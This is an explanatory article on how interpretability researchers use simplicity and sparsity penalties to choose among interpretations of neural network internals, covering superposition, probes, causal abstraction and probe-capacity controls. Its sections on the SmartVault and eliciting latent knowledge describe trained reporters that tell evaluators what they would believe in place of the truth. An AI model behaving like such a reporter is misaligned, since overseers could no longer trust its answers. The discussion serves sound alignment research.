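# Simplicity and sparsity penalties for choosing among interpretations of neural network internals

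## What an interpretation of a network's internals is, and what a penalty does

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Its designers choose the procedure and can inspect every parameter, but this doesn't give them a usable description of what the network has learned. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out by constructing interpretations, which are maps from a network's internal activity or computation to concepts or steps that a person can understand.

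Many such maps can fit the same observations of a network but give different accounts of what it represents. Researchers therefore add a penalty, also called a regulariser, which penalises some maps more than others, for example for being long or slow. The search then selects a map with a low penalty from those that fit. Most of the difficulty of the subject lies in determining whether that map is also correct.

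### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. A list of *d* numbers is a vector, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. The obvious way to interpret it is one entry (one neuron) at a time. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but many others respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection. These neurons are called polysemantic.

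So the usual unit of study is now the feature, a variable that the network itself represents, and the usual assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. On that assumption an activation vector *h* is roughly a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

where φᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and αᵢ is its strength on the present input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings. Simple linear readouts work for many concepts, but researchers have also found features that no single direction captures.

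A network has more directions available for representing features than it has neurons. Two neurons, for example, define a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions but any number of different ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on most inputs, the network stored more than two features, using directions that were not all perpendicular, despite the interference this caused. Representing more features than a network has dimensions is called superposition.

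Suppose five features, *French*, *recipe*, *law*, *code* and *verse*, have directions of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle in that order, 72 degrees apart. Each feature's reading is the projection of the activation vector onto its direction. For a text that is only French, the reading is 1 on *French*, about 0.31 on its neighbours *recipe* and *verse*, and about −0.81 on *law* and *code*. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only *French*. But if a text is a French contract, with *French* and *law* both at strength 1, the two directions add up to a vector of length about 0.62 that points exactly along *recipe*. Its activations are identical to those of a text with only *recipe* at strength 0.62, so superposition works well only when such pairs rarely occur together.

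It is still unclear how well this picture describes large language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can arise without it and methods that look for features in superposition can return readable features even when there is no superposition.

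### Three kinds of map

Some interpretations answer questions. The simplest is the probe, a small model (often a logistic regression) that researchers train to predict a labelled property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A reporter answers a wider range of questions in human terms. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a present-day example in *Activation Oracles*. Their oracle is a language model that takes another model's activation vectors and a plain question about them in its prompt, and replies in words. One of their tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. When an oracle fails such a test, the activations may lack the information, or the oracle may be unable to put it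 into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore treats the ability to put information into words as a property of the oracle, separate from what the activations contain.

A dictionary expresses a whole activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, and people must then work out what each entry means. The five labelled directions above form a small dictionary. Researchers usually learn large ones from data with a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to reconstruct activations from only a few entries at a time.

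The remaining kind describes computation. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) together help a language model pick up patterns from its prompt. A replacement is a simpler model that stands in for part of the network and produces the same output from the same input by steps that are easier to follow.

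*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) organises the field by how researchers arrive at these maps. With a dictionary, they take the network apart and then work out what each piece does. With a probe, they start from a concept people already have and look for pieces that match it. The starting point matters for penalties because a method that begins with human concepts can only return human concepts, whatever the network uses.

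The full record of every arithmetic step a network performs on an input is always an error-free interpretation of its computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this record as a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. One reason to penalise length is that people need short explanations. A separate reason is that short explanations may be more likely to be true. Evidence for one reason is not evidence for the other, so showing that people follow sparse circuits more easily does not show that the network works that way.

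### Fit plus a penalty

Nearly every method in this area picks the map *m* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\text{fit error}(m) + \lambda \times \text{penalty}(m)$$

The fit error measures how badly the map reproduces its target. For a probe or reporter, the target is a set of human labels; for a dictionary, it is the original activations; and for a replacement, it is the network's own output. The penalty measures how far the map falls short of some chosen standard of simplicity or sparsity. The number λ sets the relative weight of the fit error and the penalty.

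The formula comes from ordinary machine learning. Ghodsi's lecture slides, *Deep Learning Regularization*, give it as the training objective plus a weight times a penalty on the parameters, with the aim of good performance on new inputs. Roch's slides, *Regularization*, list another use, which is guiding the choice of a solution when a problem is underspecified. Choosing an interpretation is such a problem, because fit rarely narrows the candidates to one. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports from earlier work that the relation between circuits and the algorithms they might implement is many-to-many.

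In the French contract example, map A represents the activation vector as *French* at 1 plus *law* at 1, while map B represents it as *recipe* at 0.62. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, so their fit error is zero. If the penalty is λ times the number of active entries, A's penalty is 2λ and B's is λ, so B has the lower total for every positive λ. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, A's is 2λ and B's is 0.62λ, so B's total is lower again. But B is wrong about this text, and the total doesn't reflect the mistake because neither the fit error nor the penalty would change if the text really were a recipe.

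The size of λ matters only when the fits differ. If map B had fit the vector with an error of 0.3, its total under the counting penalty would be 0.3 + λ, compared with 2λ for A, so B would have the lower total only for λ above 0.3.

The counting penalty encodes an assumption about how features occur, and it is only as good as that assumption. Suppose each of the five features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the rest. Then *recipe* occurs alone 99 times as often as *French* and *law* occur together with nothing else, so it is reasonable to favor the single feature. If the inputs come from an archive of French contracts, where *French* and *law* often occur together, the assumption fails, but the penalty stays the same.

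In ordinary machine learning, a researcher can check whether a penalty helped by testing the model on examples held back from training. The equivalent test for an interpretation requires cases where somebody already knows what the network represents, but people most want to interpret the cases where nobody knows this.

### The SmartVault

The best-known statement of that predicament is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with so many sensors and actuators that its owner cannot operate it. An AI system operates it instead. The system's core is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system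 searches through many sequences and carries out one whose forecast looks good to a human judge.

Some sequences look good even though the diamond has been stolen. A thief might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. The owner would like to get that information by asking the predictor.

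So the owner trains a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internals, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People provide the training labels, but only for situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. To make the problem concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilistic dependencies, to infer unobserved variables from observed ones. Training could then produce two quite different reporters.

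The direct translator converts the values that the predictor has already inferred into values for the variables in the human's net, and answers from those. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has inferred and uses only the actions and the footage (including the forecast). It works out what a person would conclude from seeing them and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Is the diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training? |
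|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view of the camera | No | No | No | Yes |
| Theft behind a faked camera picture | No | No | Yes | No, since people cannot label it reliably |

The training loss depends only on situations like the top two. When people label these correctly, each label matches both what happened, which the direct translator reproduces, and what a person believes happened, which the human simulator reproduces. The two reporters therefore give the same answers there and have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which of them training would find.

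Even with correct labels, training may produce a human simulator. If people sometimes mislabel a situation, the loss favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake and the direct translator does not. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using a definition of the human simulator that covers any fallible evaluator. They show that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that is optimal under that feedback ends up simulating the evaluator.

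If two reporters fit equally well, minimising fit error plus penalty yields whichever has the lower penalty, just as with the French contract. The owner therefore needs a penalty that is higher for the human simulator than for the direct translator. ARC suspected in its call for solutions, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that better data alone would not be enough, and asked for loss terms that depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. By ARC's standard, a training strategy fails if someone can describe one coherent case in which it yields a bad reporter. A penalty that fails by this standard might still work on most networks that people actually train.

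### When the model's concepts differ from ours

Direct translation also takes work, because the two sets of variables may have little in common. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one variable for each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), whose value is whatever occupies that position. To answer the owner, the direct translator must search the positions for the diamond and check which of the human's values its coordinates fall under. A room ten metres on each side has a billion positions at a resolution of one centimetre.

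This difference between the concepts a model uses to represent the world and the concepts people use is called an ontology mismatch. The coordinate example is a mild one, because the rule connecting the two descriptions can be stated in one sentence, even if it takes a long time to run. A predictor might instead track atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast events from abstractions about whole societies without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches in which people would not recognise the model's internal structure as an abstraction at all. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, though they add that most interpretability research studies concepts that have one.

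The two reporters tie even when the model's concepts match human ones. Friedl and colleagues get their impossibility result while assuming that the system and the world share the same variables. But the farther the model's concepts lie from human ones, the more the direct translator may have to compute, while the human simulator only has to reproduce human reasoning.

Penalties differ in what they measure. A penalty on size counts the parameters of a probe or reporter, and a penalty on running time counts the computation needed for each answer. Others depend on which parts of the model a map uses, or on whether its answers to related questions and inputs contradict one another. Sparsity penalties, the usual choice for dictionaries and circuits, count active entries or connections, or add up their strengths. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a map and everything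 it leaves unexplained.

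## Why fit alone leaves many interpretations standing

When two maps fit equally well, as the direct translator and the human simulator do on their training labels, one response is to use a stricter measure of fit before adding any penalty. Matching labels or outputs is a fairly weak test, and a stronger one is to change a value inside the network and check that the output changes as the interpretation implies. Causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests, treats the network and a proposed algorithm as two systems of causes and effects. The algorithm counts as a correct description if changing one of its intermediate values has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. These tests rule out many bad interpretations, but recent proofs and experiments show that a great many others pass.

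### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces an internal value that the network computed on one input with the value it computed on another. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study these interventions on a task with four items. The correct output is "true" if both the left pair and the right pair match, or if neither does. One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. A researcher tests whether a network works this way in four steps.

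1. Run the network on a base input, say A, A, B, C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the correct output is "false".
2. Run it on a source input, say D, E, F, F. Now only the right pair matches, so the correct output is again "false".
3. Take the part of the activations that is supposed to hold the left pair's result, copy it from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
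4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now has "no match" for the left pair, from the source, and "no match" for the right pair, from the base, so its output is "true".

The network passes if it also outputs "true". The test is demanding because the network normally outputs "false" on both inputs, so it can't pass by repeating either answer. A network's interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of such tests it passes over many pairs of inputs.

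Step 3 assumes that the researcher knows where the network keeps the left pair's result. An alignment map φ supplies the location. It is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation vector *h* as a list of the same length, divided into blocks, with one block for each intermediate value in the algorithm and possibly some left over. The researcher swaps a block and then converts the list back into activations:

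$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(z_{\text{left}}^{\text{source}},\; z_{\text{rest}}^{\text{base}}\big)$$

If φ leaves *h* unchanged, each block is a set of neurons. If φ is a rotation, each block is a set of directions, which fits the usual assumption about features. But the definition of causal abstraction allows φ to be any invertible function. In practice, researchers train φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's.

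### Any algorithm on any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that the test excludes almost nothing if φ is unrestricted. For any network and any algorithm that meet the five conditions listed below, some φ makes the two agree on every interchange intervention.

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- At every layer, different inputs give different activations, so the network never loses information about its input.
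- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, the condition about different activations holds almost surely for a transformer with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding.

The conditions also suggest how such a map can work. Since the activations identify the input, φ can compute from them anything the algorithm would compute, including whether the left pair matches, and put the result in the required block. After a swap, the blocks may hold a combination that no real input produces. The inverse of φ can then send this combination to any unused activation vector that leads to the algorithm's output. In the example above, that would be a vector that the network already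 turns into "true". The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only turns the resulting vector into an output. Sutter and colleagues compare their construction to extreme overfitting because it requires perfect information about the network.

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that training will find them, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments with three kinds of map. The identity map works with individual neurons, the linear map is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and the non-linear map is an invertible neural network. They trained a small three-layer network on the matching task and tested it layer by layer. With linear maps, accuracy for the two-comparison algorithm dropped substantially at the third layer, which would normally count as evidence about where the network keeps the results of the comparisons. With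 non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so this evidence disappeared. The most complex maps still reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights, which had never learned the task.

Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate value, which records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, the most complex map was close to perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to get the answers right around step 3,000. The theorem assumes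 a network that solves the task, so these experiments show a failure beyond the one it proves.

Other results from the same experiments are more encouraging. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own over the course of training. The non-linear maps did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, so testing on a new kind of input can reveal a false map. One algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first item and computes the answer from there, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for it.

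Restricting φ to linear maps amounts to an infinite penalty on non-linear ones. This gives sensible results here, but it would miss any value that a network represents non-linearly, and there is good evidence that some networks do this. Allowing every φ makes the test nearly uninformative. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and compare the problem to the older, unresolved dispute about how powerful a probe should be. Their results incline them towards linear maps, but they say they can't formally justify this preference.

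### Counting the interpretations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the problem arises only with elaborate maps. They used networks small enough to list the candidate interpretations, and checked whether interpretations are identifiable, meaning that only one candidate meets the stated criteria, apart from trivial relabelling.

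The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. For instance, "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*" have the same outputs but different intermediate steps. An interpretation has to identify the steps the network uses and the neurons that carry them out.

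Méloux and colleagues searched for interpretations starting both from circuits and from algorithms. In the first search, they tried every subset of the network's neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in a circuit a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, they took two candidate formulas and looked for ways to map them onto sets of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each formula.

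The 159 mappings had already passed a minimality filter, which compares mappings by set inclusion and removes redundant ones. This filter doesn't keep only the interpretation with the fewest neurons, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity and sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments either. They also doubt that a size penalty would be a good tiebreaker, because one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject either of two candidates that describe entirely different algorithms.

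The number of interpretations that fit grows quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The counts for circuits are too low because the search skipped denser circuits and any gate spread over several neurons.

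The implications for large models are unclear. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has far more to do than compute XOR, so it might have fewer interpretations for the same reason, but the number of interpretations also grew with network size. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large network, but Méloux and colleagues examined the last few layers of a network that was larger than the logic-gate networks and told handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

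### Two pathways that no symmetric penalty can separate

Comparison with random networks is one way to rule out bad interpretations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparently significant responses from a standard analysis. The paper recommends running every interpretability method on randomised copies of the network as well. In one test, probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies.

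This check can show that a good fit means little, but it can't help us choose between two interpretations that both fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which a preference for simplicity doesn't help either. An input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output always equals *X*, and either node alone would produce it. A circuit keeps some of the nodes and sets the rest to 0.

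Three circuits reproduce the output exactly: node *A* alone, node *B* alone, and both together. A penalty on size rules out the circuit with both nodes but leaves the other two tied. Exchanging *A* and *B* doesn't change the network, but it turns one of the tied circuits into the other. Any penalty unaffected by the exchange must therefore give them the same value, whether it measures size, running time or description length. Only an arbitrary preference, such as favouring whichever node comes first in the code, could break the tie.

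More tests do break it. Suppose a researcher forces one node to 1 while the input is 0.

| Test | Network's output | *A* alone | *B* alone | *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *X* = 1, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 0, force *A* to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *X* = 0, force *B* to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches in every row, but the size penalty removed it. A large enough penalty would remove it again even with the new tests. Suppose *X* is 1 half the time and the fit error averages over five equally weighted tests, one with no change and four that each force one of the nodes to 0 or 1. The two-node circuit has an error of 0, while each one-node circuit has an error of 0.2. If the penalty is λ per node, the totals are 2λ and 0.2 + λ, so for λ above 0.2 the search selects an incomplete circuit.

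*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why many interpretations can fit. The class of allowed interpretations may be too flexible, as with unrestricted alignment maps, and the right remedy is then to restrict or penalise that class. Alternatively, the network itself may contain several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, and the remedy is then to test the network with further interventions. Adding interventions can never enlarge the set of interpretations that fit perfectly. Choosing them was easy in the example because its designers knew which nodes to force. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

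### Training that is indifferent between two reporters

The SmartVault's owner faces a similar tie, but between trained systems that answer questions. Friedl and colleagues give conditions under which training may fail to select the honest system. In their model, a system answers questions about variables in its environment, and an evaluator rewards each answer that agrees with the evaluator's own best guess. A system is robustly capable on a set of situations if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward in all of them. A training strategy is indifferent between two systems if, for all its developers know, it may produce either.

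Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluator. As with the two reporters, a system that aims to give the evaluator's answer earns the same full reward in training as one that aims to give the true answer. In one of their examples, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct. If an engineer labels every training example correctly, the labels fit "is this code correct?" and "would the engineer call it correct?" equally well. The two questions have different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

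Under their other theorem, learnable mistakes in training turn every robustly capable system into a simulator of the evaluator. Mistakes are learnable if, given what the system can observe, the best guess about the truth sometimes differs from the best guess about what the evaluator will say. Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect. The theorem also assumes that the system's answers affect only its reward, and it holds for almost all environments of that kind.

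The two theorems differ in how much a penalty could help. The possibility result applies only to indifferent strategies, so a strategy could avoid it by using a penalty that is higher for the simulator than for the honest system. Friedl and colleagues don't propose such a penalty, and their proof gives no reason to think that size, speed or any other simple property would favour honesty. A badly chosen penalty would also end the indifference, but by reliably selecting the simulator.

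When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, the penalty has to outweigh a difference in training error. Suppose the evaluator is predictably wrong on 2% of the training questions. The simulator matches all the labels and the honest system misses 2%, so the honest system has the lower total loss only if its advantage on the penalty, multiplied by λ, is greater than 0.02. The theorem would then not apply, because training would select a system that earns less than the maximum reward. The same λ could also favor a system that gets a different 2% of the questions wrong for reasons unrelated to honesty, since the loss is the same whether the mistake is in the label or in the answer.

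Both theorems assume no ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues point out that honesty is hard even to define without this assumption, because a question may be about something missing from the system's model of the world.

### Whether an interpretation has to be unique

Some researchers reply that nobody needs a unique interpretation. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict or control what a network does, and two explanations that do this equally well are equally good. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and describe a dispute in which it was central. Makelov and colleagues had objected that interventions on learned directions can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues answered, in part, that the explanation still let people predict and manipulate the network's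 behaviour. Both claims can be true, because the first concerns describing the mechanism and the second concerns predicting and controlling behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic position, with conditions. Researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once they have chosen, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily.

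It may also be possible to say something useful about a network without choosing one interpretation of it. Sun and Toneva developed a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to state what it is. The test makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether the internal representations of the two sets of variants are harder to tell apart than one would expect from different algorithms. They tried it on 600 networks built to detect permutations by six known methods. Networks that used different sorting methods had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with networks that used counting. When they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, they relied on circuits that other researchers had found, so errors in those circuits could affect the comparison.

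The pragmatic reply is strongest when the rival explanations give the same answers to every question people care about. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give identical experimental predictions, so a physicist can use either. Circuits *A* and *B* don't meet this condition, because someone who believed that *A* alone produced the output, and deleted it to stop the behaviour, would find that the behaviour continued. The direct translator and the human simulator don't meet it either, since they give opposite answers about the diamond when a thief has faked the camera picture.

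## Limiting the capacity of probes

The alignment maps that fitted untrained networks did so by carrying out the algorithm's computation themselves. Probes can similarly compute the property they are meant to find in the network. To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the activations at one layer, and fits the probe to predict the labels from those activations, keeping the network's parameters fixed. If the probe also does well on new examples, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the labelled property.

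A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and turns these scores into probabilities. A multilayer probe first passes the activations through hidden layers, so it can also find properties that no weighted sum captures. Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy may then show only that the probe has learned the task.

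### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang estimated how much a probe can learn on its own by training it on labels that the network could not have learned. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so *dog* might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

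| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, reading only 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely affected its accuracy on real tags but lowered its accuracy on random tags by 12 points. Penalising large weights also helped at some settings. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to regularise probes, slightly lowered this probe's selectivity to 4.1.

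Restricting the probe lowers its accuracy on harder tasks. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, against 89.0% for the nearest equivalent of a linear probe. They concluded that ELMo contains some information about syntax that the simpler probe cannot extract.

Selectivity also depends on the activations. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. This helps a probe predict random tags, and also real ones, since most words are usually used as one part of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that success on a control task can only be due to the probe. Its prompt-based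 probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

A control task is useful only if it captures the shortcut a probe might take, and that shortcut differs between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this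 control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### Counting the bits needed to learn the labels

Measuring selectivity requires a second set of labels and often a search for the right probe size. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose measuring both how hard the labels are to learn and how well the probe finally predicts them. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both use a probe that gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct.

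Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so in what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the labels in growing blocks. The first block costs log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If block *i* ends at example *tᵢ*, there are *S* blocks, and *pᵢ* is the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* examples, the total is

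$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where *hⱼ* is an activation vector and *yⱼ* its label.

Suppose there are 800 labels, each with four possible values. For simplicity, suppose also that a probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Block | Real property: probability | Cost in bits | Random tags: probability | Cost in bits |
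|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 0.25 | 200 | 0.25 | 200 |
| Next 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.25 | 200 |
| Next 200 | 0.8 | 64 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Last 400 | 0.9 | 61 | 0.8 | 129 |
| Total | | 425 | | 729 |

After training on all 800 labels, the two probes might be equally accurate on new examples. The code for the random tags is still 304 bits longer, because their probe needed more examples to learn them.

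Voita and Titov found a starker case in ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. Their probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten combinations of probe depth and width, the probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

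Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another tagging experiment, probes reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the lowest layer. The codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long, respectively.

Voita and Titov also tried a code that transmits the probe's weights explicitly. Its length is a fit error plus a penalty, both in bits, and minimising it removes unneeded units from the probe. On the lowest layer, a probe that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 33 and 49 of them for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang reached roughly the same result by choosing a small hidden layer by hand.

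### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to restricting probes at all. If the aim is to find out how much information activations contain about a property, they argue, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information between the activations *R* and the label *T*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

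Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so subtracting this loss from *H*(*T*) gives a lower bound on the information, which is tighter for better probes.

For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy *H*(*T*) at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.23 bits, so they estimated that BERT's activations contain at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A weaker probe with a loss of 1 bit would have lowered the estimate to 2.61 bits without any change in BERT. On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a false dichotomy when they ask whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn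 the task only from information in the activations.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. They argue that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also dispute Hewitt and Liang's interpretation of an example in which a multilayer probe often mistook singular names ending in *s*, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plurals. A linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the multilayer probe was combining cues in a way that misrepresented ELMo, whereas Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a better probe was needed.

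If every sentence produces different activations, which is also an assumption of the theorem on unrestricted alignment maps, one could in principle recover each sentence from its activations. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and say that we would learn about language and nothing about BERT from a perfect probe. So mutual information is a poor measure of what a network has learned, and a restriction on the probe must serve some purpose other than estimating it.

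### Information that is easy to use

The obvious reason to limit a probe's capacity is to find out which information a network has made easy to extract. The text of a sentence already determines each word's part of speech, but working it out takes computation, and a network may do that work in its early layers so that later ones can use the result. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who prefer simple probes often have this aim in mind, but say that ease of extraction needs a proper definition, and that counting a probe's layers doesn't provide one.

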